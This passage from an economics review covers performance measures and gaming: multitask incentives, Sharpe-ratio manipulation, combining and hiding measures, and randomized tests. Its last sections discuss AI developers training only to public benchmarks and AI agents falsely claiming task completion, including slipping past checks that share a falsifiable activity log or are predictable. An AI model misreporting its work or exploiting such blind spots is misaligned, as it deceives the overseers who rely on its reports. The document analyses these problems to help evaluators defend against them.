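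Now the headteacher rewards the test with a weight of 1. If effort is harder for teachers the further they depart from their habits, each adds one unit of effort to tested work and none to untested work. Scores rise by one point. An extra point used to go with two extra points of quality, but now it brings only one. Scores and quality are still perfectly correlated across teachers, so the headteacher can't see the problem from the correlation, even though the noisy measure would have been worth more if r var(noise) was below 2.

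She learned from the original correlation which teachers already worked hard, but to choose a measure to reward, she needed to know what teachers would do to gain an extra point.

Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, report that Baker uses this reasoning to explain why school systems give standardised tests but do not use the results to motivate teachers. They add that leaving test scores out of a bonus formula may not remove the incentive to teach to the test, because a school may still treat high scores as a sign of talent when it sets later salaries or decides who teaches which class. Test scores then have a positive weight in teachers' incentives, even though that weight is not written into any contract.

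### Effort that only raises the score

The formula also covers an agent whose second kind of effort is pure manipulation. Suppose f = (1, 0) and g = (1, m), so a unit of manipulation adds m points to the score and nothing to quality. Then

b = 1 / (1 + m² + r var(noise))

and the measure is worth half that amount. Without noise or manipulation, the best weight is 1 and the value is 0.5. If m is 1, they fall to 0.5 and 0.25, and if m is 2, to 0.2 and 0.1.

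Manipulation enters this formula exactly as noise does. A noiseless measure with m = 1 has the same best weight and value as a measure that has r var(noise) = 1 and that nobody can manipulate. Holmström and Milgrom make a similar point in a footnote, where they say the cost of manipulation can be chosen so that the best incentives are the same as in their model of noise. The scores would still differ. At a weight of 0.5, the agent adds half a point through real work in both cases, but when the measure can be manipulated, the agent also adds half a point through manipulation, which the employer has to discount.

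### Tasks that compete or support each other

The analysis so far has assumed that more effort on one task does not make the other harder. In practice, a teacher who spends longer on test preparation may have less energy for the rest of the job. Skills can also support each other. For example, literature is easier to teach to pupils who read fluently.

We can allow for this in the example of the two teaching tasks by adding a term c × e₁ × e₂ to the cost of effort, with both efforts measured relative to the teacher's habitual levels. A teacher who adds a unit of tested work then cuts untested work by half a unit if c is 0.5, and adds half a unit of it if c is −0.5. The table compares the exact measure of the first task with a noisy measure of both tasks for which r var(noise) is 2.

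| Relation between the tasks | Value of the exact, narrow measure | Value of the noisy, broad measure |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (c = 0.5) | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| They are independent (c = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| They support each other (c = −0.5) | 1.50 | 1.33 |

The best weight on the narrow measure is 1 − c, which falls to zero as the tasks approach perfect substitutes, as in the builder's case. A headteacher who wants to pay by test results therefore needs to know whether test preparation displaces other teaching or makes it easier.

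Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off*, proves that a perfectly aligned measure is sure to beat every equally precise misaligned one only if all tasks are equally costly and do not affect each other. Suppose again that f = (1, 1), but effort on the second task is four times as costly. With r var(noise) equal to 2, an aligned measure with g = (1, 1) is worth 0.24. A measure that ignores the second task but responds more strongly to the first, with g = (1.41, 0), is worth 0.25. The aligned measure is worth less because some of its limited precision goes to tracking the second task, on which the agent will do little work anyway.

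Budde therefore suggests comparing the efforts a measure would induce with those the employer would ideally want, instead of comparing f and g directly. This tests alignment better, but the employer must know how hard each task is for the agent.

### Noise and volatility

In the standard theory, employers should use less incentive pay when results are more uncertain. Prendergast questioned the evidence for this in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002). Gürtler writes in *Performance Measurement Technologies and the Trade-off of Risk and Incentives* (2007) that studies of sharecroppers and franchisees clearly find the opposite, while the results for executives are mixed.

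One explanation, which Gürtler attributes to a 2003 paper by Baker and Jorgensen, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Noise does not affect what the agent should do. Volatility changes how productive his effort is, and he learns about it after signing the contract but before acting. More noise always lowers the best weight, but more volatility may raise it, because the employer wants him to use what he has learned.

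Suppose a salesperson who is indifferent to risk can sell or pad his figures, and each unit of padding adds 1 point to his score. If each unit of selling effort always adds 1 to both quality and score, the best weight is 0.5 and the measure is worth 0.25, as in the earlier example of manipulation. Now suppose each unit of selling effort adds 2 to both in half the weeks and 0 in the rest, and he knows which kind of week it is before he starts work. He sells only in the good weeks, so the best weight rises to 0.67 and the measure is worth 0.67. If he learned this only after he had worked, the best weight would still be 0.5.

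Volatility can also make a measure worse. Suppose selling effort always adds 1 to quality and padding is impossible, but the sales system records double in half the weeks and nothing in the rest. If the salesperson doesn't know which weeks count, he works steadily and the measure is worth 0.5. If he does know, he can game the measure without falsifying anything, by working only in the weeks that count. The best weight on the measure then halves, and the measure is worth 0.25.

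Budde (2007), in *Variance analysis and linear contracts in agencies with distorted performance measures*, shows that an agent's private knowledge can help or hurt the employer. The best weight on the score is E[δφ]/E[φ²], where δ is how much a unit of effort adds to quality and φ is how much it adds to the score. In one example, δ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and φ equals δ plus a constant. The two are perfectly correlated, yet if the constant is large, the employer gains almost nothing from the agent's knowledge of δ. Each unit of effort then adds so much to the score that she has to use a low weight to stop him working too hard, and with a low weight his effort hardly varies with δ. With the best weight, the measure is worth 0.167 if the constant is zero and 0.129 if it is 10, compared with 0.125 if the agent knew nothing about δ.

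Gürtler offers another explanation for strong incentives in risky settings: employers respond to noise by improving their measures. Suppose r is 1 and a monitoring system would cut the variance of the noise to a quarter. The system is worth 0.15 to the employer when the standard deviation of the noise is 1, and 0.166 when it is 1.5. If the system costs 0.16, she buys it only in the noisier setting, where the best weight is then 0.64, compared with 0.5 in the less noisy one. Both explanations could hold at once, and evidence that incentives are stronger in risky jobs can't distinguish between them.

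### When manipulation reveals hard work

Manipulation can occasionally make a measure more useful. In *Performance Measure Manipulation*, Demski (1998) considers an employer who wants a manager to work hard in each of two years. In his numerical example, a year's output is 0, 1 or 2 units, because the manager has two independent chances to produce a unit. Each chance succeeds 80% of the time if he works hard and 20% if he does not. The employer sees the total for both years but relies on the manager to report the output of the first. A manager who already knows part of the second year's output when he reports can move one unit between the years without an auditor noticing.

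If misreporting were impossible, the cheapest pay scheme would give the manager 12,929 for a year with no output, 20,228 for a year with one unit and 20,545 for a year with two. Under this scheme, a manager who produces nothing in the first year and two units in the second earns 33,474. If he can instead report one unit in each year, which accountants call income smoothing, he earns 40,456.

Demski first supposes that only a manager who has worked hard in both years gets the early information, perhaps because he knows his customers better. Smoothing then protects a hard-working manager, but not a lazy one, from the low pay of an unlucky year. The employer can therefore get the same effort for an expected wage below the 40,277 she would pay if smoothing were impossible. A scheme that removed the temptation to smooth would cost her 40,407.

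If every manager can smooth equally easily, smoothing only adds noise, and the employer is never better off than if it were impossible. She may still do best to tolerate it when managers rarely get the early information, because changing everyone's incentives to prevent it would cost more than the occasional false report.

Demski's argument defends manipulation only in a narrow case, where the manager can do no more than move output between years and the employer eventually sees the true total. It also depends on hard-working managers being better able to smooth their reports. If the managers best able to do so were those with the most compliant accountants, a firm that rewarded smooth reports would reward the wrong people.

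### A performance measure designed against gaming

An evaluator can also replace a measure that agents can easily game. Investors often judge funds by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, show how managers can raise this and other popular measures without any skill at picking investments.

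The Sharpe ratio treats unusually good returns as risk. Suppose a fund's excess returns in four quarters are 1%, 3%, −1% and 13%. The average is 4%, the standard deviation is 5.4% and the Sharpe ratio is 0.74. If the manager had thrown away eight of the 13 percentage points in the last quarter, the ratio would have risen to 0.89, although investors would have been strictly worse off. Real managers can raise the ratio without wasting money by selling options that give the buyer any gains above a certain level. The price they receive for the options raises their returns in ordinary quarters.

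Managers can also adjust their risk in response to past results. Suppose a fund has an expected excess return of 1% a month, with a standard deviation of 5%, but has averaged 2% by luck over the first half of its record. Halving the fund's risk for the second half raises its expected Sharpe ratio over the whole record from about 0.30 to 0.31, because the lucky months count for more. After a poor start, the manager would do better to increase the risk.

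Goetzmann and colleagues require a replacement measure to rise with every return, so that throwing money away never helps. Extra return should count for less when returns are already high, so that pointless risk lowers the score. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels similarly require pay to make the agent's utility concave in output. Goetzmann and colleagues also require each period's contribution to be independent of the others, so that a manager cannot gain by reacting to his past luck. The measure also has to be consistent with market prices, so that a manager without special information cannot expect to improve his score by trading options or moving away from a benchmark such as a market index.

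These requirements lead to a measure of the form

score = ln(average of [(1 + return)/(1 + safe return)]^(1 − r)) / (1 − r)

where r is now the risk aversion built into the measure, chosen so that holding the benchmark is best for an uninformed manager. The result is roughly the steady excess return that an investor with this risk aversion would find as good as the fund's actual record. With r set to 3 and a safe return of zero, the fund in the example scores 0.035. If the manager throws away the eight points, its score falls to 0.019.

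The measure is "manipulation-proof" only in the sense that an uninformed manager cannot raise his expected score through trading. It offers no protection if he reports false returns. Like any measure based only on past returns, it also cannot reveal risks that have not yet led to losses.

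## Combining, hiding and randomising several measures

An evaluator who cannot find one measure that resists gaming can combine several. If the measures' errors are independent noise, each extra measure makes the average more accurate. But some measures are easier to game than others, and an evaluator who doesn't know which may add the easiest one. Inflated results on that measure can then affect the average more than real differences in quality do.

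### Mean, median and minimum

Suppose a firm gives each applicant four tests, and each result is the applicant's quality plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the four results has a standard deviation of 0.50, the median (the average of the middle two) about 0.55, and the minimum about 0.70. The minimum is also about one point too low on average, but this affects all applicants equally. The mean is therefore the best of the three when noise is the only error.

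Now suppose an applicant with a quality of 5 finds a way to add 12 points to one test. The table leaves out ordinary noise.

| Applicant | Results | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 7, honest | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Quality 5, games one test | 5, 5, 5, 17 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Quality 5, games two tests | 5, 5, 17, 17 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Quality 7, honest but ill for one test | 1, 7, 7, 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 1 |

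The applicant who games one test has a higher mean than an honest applicant with a quality of 7, but her median and minimum are still 5. If the results are noisy, her inflated result would raise the mean by 3 points, the median by about 0.4 and the minimum by about 0.2. The median therefore has a lower average squared error than the mean if more than about one applicant in 180 games one test.

The median fails once she can game two tests. The minimum works as long as there is one test she can't game, and the firm doesn't need to know which one. But it lets one unlucky result ruin a good applicant's chances. A compromise is to average the logarithms of the results, which reduces the influence of very high ones. Converted back to the original scale, the average is 6.8 for the applicant who games one test, just below the honest applicant's 7, but 4.3 for the applicant who was ill.

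Applicants who know the rule will also change which tests they game. Suppose each extra point on the firm's summary is worth 8 to an applicant, and adding *a* points to a test costs *a*²/2. The table shows how far an applicant would raise each summary if she started with equal results on all four tests.

| How easy the tests are to game | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally easy | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
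| One costs a ninth as much as the others | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| One is impossible to game | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0 |

The median does worst when the tests are equally easy, because an applicant can ignore one and concentrate on the other three. If the firm uses the minimum, she has to raise her result on the hardest test as well. When some applicants can inflate their results more easily than others, the firm cannot simply subtract the inflation, so a summary that is easier to inflate will usually contain larger errors.

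The task is simpler if the evaluator knows that one source of information is safe from manipulation. *Deterring gaming with imperfect evaluation methods* proposes adding such information to a manipulable measure. A fall in an agent's score as the evaluation improves indicates gaming, and the evaluator can use the size of the fall to estimate the true result. The paper's payment scheme works less well if agents dislike risk or the evaluator can't impose large enough losses on them.

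### Weights for measures that differ in manipulability

An evaluator who knows how much gaming ability varies on each measure can weight the measures accordingly. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) models a company that combines several features of a borrower into a credit score. A lender sees only the score and uses it to predict the borrower's quality. As in Frankel and Kartik's single-score model, the borrower raises each feature by its weight times her gaming ability, but here that ability differs between features.

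Suppose there are two features, each equal to quality plus noise plus manipulation. Quality and the noise in each feature have variance 1. Gaming ability has standard deviation 1 on the first feature and 2 on the second, and is unrelated to quality. Ball's equations then give the following weights and errors.

| Arrangement | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Average squared error |
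|---|---|---|---|
| Lender uses weights that ignore gaming | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.395 |
| Lender sees both features and uses them as well as he can | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Lender sees only the best score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Lender commits to the best rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

The best score gives the second feature less weight than the data alone would justify, so that borrowers manipulate it less. A lender who could see the features behind this score would prefer weights of 0.335 and 0.289. But if borrowers expected him to use his own weights, they would manipulate the second feature more. Hiding the features prevents him from reweighting them, because he cannot tell how much each contributed to the score.

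The company cannot lower both weights the way a lender with full commitment would. If it did, the lender would notice that the scores varied too little and would react more strongly to each point of the score. To keep the score correct on average, the company gives the first feature more weight than the data justify. If there is only one feature, the lender can work it out exactly from a linear score, so hiding it achieves nothing.

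In this example, most of the improvement comes from accounting for gaming, and hiding the features reduces the error by less than 1%. An evaluator with limited time should therefore find out which measures people can manipulate before worrying about secrecy.

Ball also shows which features the company should underweight most, compared with what the data would justify. They are those with the lowest value of

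(standard deviation of noise)³ / standard deviation of gaming ability

One reason to underweight a feature is that borrowers vary greatly in their ability to game it. Accuracy is a less obvious reason, because an accurate feature gets a large weight, which gives borrowers a strong incentive to manipulate it. The accurate feature still gets more weight than a noisy one, other things being equal. The formula assumes that the noise in different features is independent, which is doubtful for many credit records.

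### Keeping the weights secret

The evaluator can also hide the weights from the agents. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of the syllabus an examination would cover, so that they would have to learn all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) cites this argument and a similar proposal for English hospitals. It also describes how American law schools gamed a ranking with published weights, for example by creating jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

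In one model, an employer wants balanced effort on two tasks, but the worker finds one of them easier, and only he knows which. If the employer announces how much each task counts towards his pay, the worker concentrates too much on the easier one. If she leaves him unsure which task will earn more, he has a reason to divide his effort, provided he dislikes risk.

Suppose a worker has ten hours and produces 1.1 units an hour on his easier task and one unit an hour on the other. After he finishes, a coin toss decides which task counts, and the employer pays him $100 for each unit he produced on that task. If he spends all his time on the easier task, he gets $1,100 or nothing, an average of $550. If he divides his time equally, he gets $550 or $500, an average of $525. A worker who is indifferent to risk chooses the first option. But if his satisfaction rises with the square root of his pay,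 the first option is worth the same to him as a guaranteed $275, so he divides his time almost equally.

He bears little risk in this case, because he has protected himself against either result of the toss. The risk is larger if he is much better at one task. If he produces two units an hour on his easier task, he spends two-thirds of his time on it and gets either $1,333 or $333. This averages $833 but is worth only $750 to him, so the employer would have to pay him more to make up for the risk. Ederer and colleagues find that hidden weights are nevertheless better than any announced weights in some settings.

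The argument fails for agents who don't mind risk, because they respond only to the average weight. In Ball's model, where borrowers are indifferent to risk, the best linear score is not random. A large firm that sells thousands of products through a shopping site may behave more like these borrowers than like a worker whose income depends on one coin toss.

Secrecy can also make gaming less predictable. Ball points out that hiding a rule may improve accuracy if it reduces every agent's return from manipulation equally, but may reduce accuracy if agents form different beliefs about the rule. Suppose all applicants would inflate their scores on a published test by four points, which the firm could subtract. If the firm hides the rule, applicants with friends inside it may add eight points to their scores on the test that counts, while others spend their effort on tests that don't. The firm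 can then no longer correct the scores by subtracting the same amount from everyone. Determined agents may also work out the rule from the firm's decisions, as the Kenyan fraudster did with his 30 SIM cards.

### Random decisions

An evaluator can publish her rule and still make the decision partly random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half the agents are qualified and score 2, while the other half are unqualified and score 1. An unqualified agent can raise its score to 2 at a cost of half the value of acceptance. No higher score exists, so the evaluator cannot set a threshold above what unqualified agents can reach.

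If she accepts everyone with a 2, all the unqualified agents raise their scores, and she is right only half the time. No other fixed rule does better. If she instead accepts everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1, raising the score increases an agent's chance of acceptance only from 50% to 100%, which doesn't outweigh the effort. Nobody manipulates, and she is right 75% of the time, but she has to accept half the unqualified agents to deter manipulation.

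*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proves that the best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed rule, and is more accurate under some conditions. The first part is true by definition, since a fixed rule is a random rule that uses only probabilities of zero and one. An evaluator who chooses the wrong probabilities can still do worse than with a fixed rule.

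Randomness can also be combined with a stricter standard. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez‐Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies tests used to approve or reject agents who can secretly falsify what the test measures. The best tests set a higher standard than the evaluator wants and give some agents below her true standard a chance of approval. Agents who meet the true standard falsify their results to reach the higher one, while the chance of approval discourages those below the true standard from doing the same.

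Suppose that marks run from 0 to 10, the evaluator wants to approve agents whose true mark is at least 9, and the burden on an agent of falsifying each mark is a third of the value of approval. Agents will falsify up to two marks to be sure of approval, so a bar at 9 would also let in agents whose true mark is 7 or 8. A bar at 10 would exclude the 7s but still let in the 8s, and the bar can't go any higher because 10 is the top mark.

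| Rule | Wrong decisions | Cost to qualified agents |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only marks of 10 | Approves all agents with a true mark of 8 | Those with a 9 pay a third of the value of approval |
| Approve all 10s and a third of the 8s and 9s | Approves a third of those with a true mark of 8 | Those with a 9 pay a third of the value of approval |
| Approve all 10s, two-thirds of the 9s and a third of the 8s | Approves a third of those with an 8 and rejects a third of those with a 9 | None |

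Under the second rule, an agent with an 8 would gain two-thirds of the value of approval by reaching 10, but falsifying two marks would offset the whole gain, so it stays at 8. An agent with a 9 would gain as much, and falsifying one mark would offset only half of it, so it falsifies the mark and gets approved. Perez-Richet and Skreta describe this kind of test. In an earlier version of their paper (2018), they found that the best test gives the evaluator at least half of what she would gain if she knew every agent's true type.

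The third rule removes all reason to falsify. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of costs, a rule of this kind is always among the best if the evaluator gives equal weight to wrong decisions and qualified agents' manipulation costs. Here the third rule ties with the second, because wrongly rejecting a third of the agents with a 9 counts the same as making all of them bear a manipulation cost equal to a third of the value of approval. If the evaluator cares only about wrong decisions, the second rule is better.

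Random rules are hard to keep to. Once nobody manipulates, scores show exactly who is qualified, and the evaluator will want to reject the unqualified agents she promised a chance of acceptance. Braverman and Garg show that this temptation exists whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one. It is especially strong when many evaluators compete, as with underweighting a single score. Random rules also treat agents with identical scores differently, which may be illegal and will seem unfair to those who lose.

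### Measurement noise as a substitute

Measurement noise can discourage manipulation without requiring the evaluator to keep a promise. Suppose, in Braverman and Garg's two-score example, that qualified agents always get a 2, but unqualified agents who do nothing get a 2 half the time by luck. The evaluator accepts only agents who score 2. An unqualified agent has a 50% chance of acceptance without manipulating, so it is not worthwhile to give up half the value of acceptance to guarantee a 2. The evaluator is right 75% of the time, as with the random rule.

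The agents face the same chances in both cases, but an evaluator who draws lots knows which agents have a 1 and can break her promise. When the measurement is noisy, she can't tell which 2s are due to luck. Two-thirds of the agents with a 2 are qualified, so accepting all of them is still her best choice after she sees the scores.

More accurate measurement can therefore make her decisions worse. Suppose she tests every agent twice, with independent luck. Anyone who gets a 1 on either test must be unqualified, so she will reject them. An unqualified agent who does nothing has only a 25% chance of acceptance. Manipulation raises this to 100% for half the value of acceptance, so all the unqualified agents manipulate, and her accuracy falls back to 50%. She would do better with only one test. When nobody can manipulate, a second test never makes a sensible evaluator less accurate.

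Noise can also reduce unfairness between groups. Braverman and Garg consider two groups with the same qualifications, one of which finds manipulation easier. An evaluator who uses one threshold for everybody sets it mainly to suit the larger group, so her decisions about the smaller group are less accurate, whether its members find manipulation harder or easier. With enough noise, nobody manipulates and the decisions are equally accurate for both groups. Braverman and Garg suggest that policymakers could restrict the information that institutions see, since this is easier to enforce than a promise to decide at random. But they do not show that noise helps in general, and enough of it would make any test useless.

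### Private benchmarks

AI developers have a reason to train their models for the tasks in well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model an evaluator who wants a system to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of them. Training for a known task does improve the system at it, so the problem is that developers neglect the other tasks, as when teachers neglect material that isn't tested.

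Suppose ten tasks matter equally and the evaluator has tests for six. If she publishes the six, the developer has no reason to train for the other four. If she keeps them private and picks one at random, the developer will train for every task it thinks she might pick. If it thinks she may have tests for all ten, it will train for all ten, including the four she doesn't know about. The method relies on the developer knowing more than the evaluator and overestimating what she knows.

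Each round of testing reveals more of what she knows. A single random task gives a very noisy score, so she will want to average several, say k, which divides the variance by about k. But the developer then learns faster which tasks never appear. Suppose the developer starts with the right beliefs about which tasks matter. If B is the largest difference that two systems could show on any task, Truong and colleagues prove that

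shortfall in average performance ≤ 4B × m / (m + N)

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number that exist.

This guarantee stops being useful once m reaches a third of N, because the bound is then at least B, and the shortfall can never exceed B anyway. With 400 tasks in total, that happens after 34 rounds if the evaluator reveals four tasks a round, and after five rounds if she reveals 32. The benchmark may still work well after that, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

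The evaluator can restore the developer's uncertainty by finding and filling gaps in her tests, for example by following up users' complaints. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a large set of test questions. The tasks drew on eight skills, but the evaluator could at first test only four. When she added no new kinds of task, the shortfall kept growing, and it grew faster when she revealed more tasks per round. When she filled gaps regularly, it rose and then fell. The worst policy was to reveal many tasks and fill gaps slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

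Private tests have drawbacks too. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the questions are sound or the marking is fair, and scores from different random draws are harder to compare. Adding new tests can also be slow. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

### Independent checks

Several imperfect checks can together catch most false claims. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, considers AI agents that report whether they have completed a task. If the checks work independently, the chance that a false claim escapes all of them is

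(1 − detection rate of check 1) × (1 − detection rate of check 2) × …

Three independent checks that each catch 50% of false claims together miss 0.5³, or 12.5%. They also reduce the penalty needed to deter false claims. With one check, the penalty must be as large as the gain from an undetected false claim, but with three, a seventh of that gain is enough, because a false claim is seven times as likely to be caught as missed.

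The product does not limit the share of accepted claims that are false. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are false. The three checks will miss about 112 of them, and if they accept all 100 true claims, more than half of the accepted claims will be false. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were false instead, the share would be 3%.

Rejecting a claim that fails any check has the same weakness as using the minimum of several test results. If each check wrongly flags 5% of true claims, three independent checks together wrongly flag about 14%. The evaluator can reduce this harm by investigating flagged claims instead of rejecting them automatically.

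A shared blind spot is more serious. Suppose all three checks rely on the same activity log, and 30% of false claims come with a falsified log that none of the checks can detect. If each check catches half of all false claims, it must catch about 71% of the rest. The three checks together then miss all of the 30% and about 2% of the rest, or 32% of all false claims. Ten more checks that use the same log would still leave 30% undetected.

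Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal this problem, since each still catches 50%. The evaluator could instead submit false claims of her own and count how many escape all three, but she might not think of falsifying the log. An agent who discovers the blind spot can use it every time, and then the checks catch nothing.

Su recommends that evaluators report where their checks are not independent, and notes that different kinds of check have different weaknesses. An agent can lie in its own report, other software can alter the record of its actions, and an automatic test of the result may be too narrow. Checks that use different evidence are therefore less likely to miss the same problems than three versions of the same test. Su also advises evaluators to choose at random which claims to check, because an agent that can predict the checks can make false claims only when they won't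 be checked.
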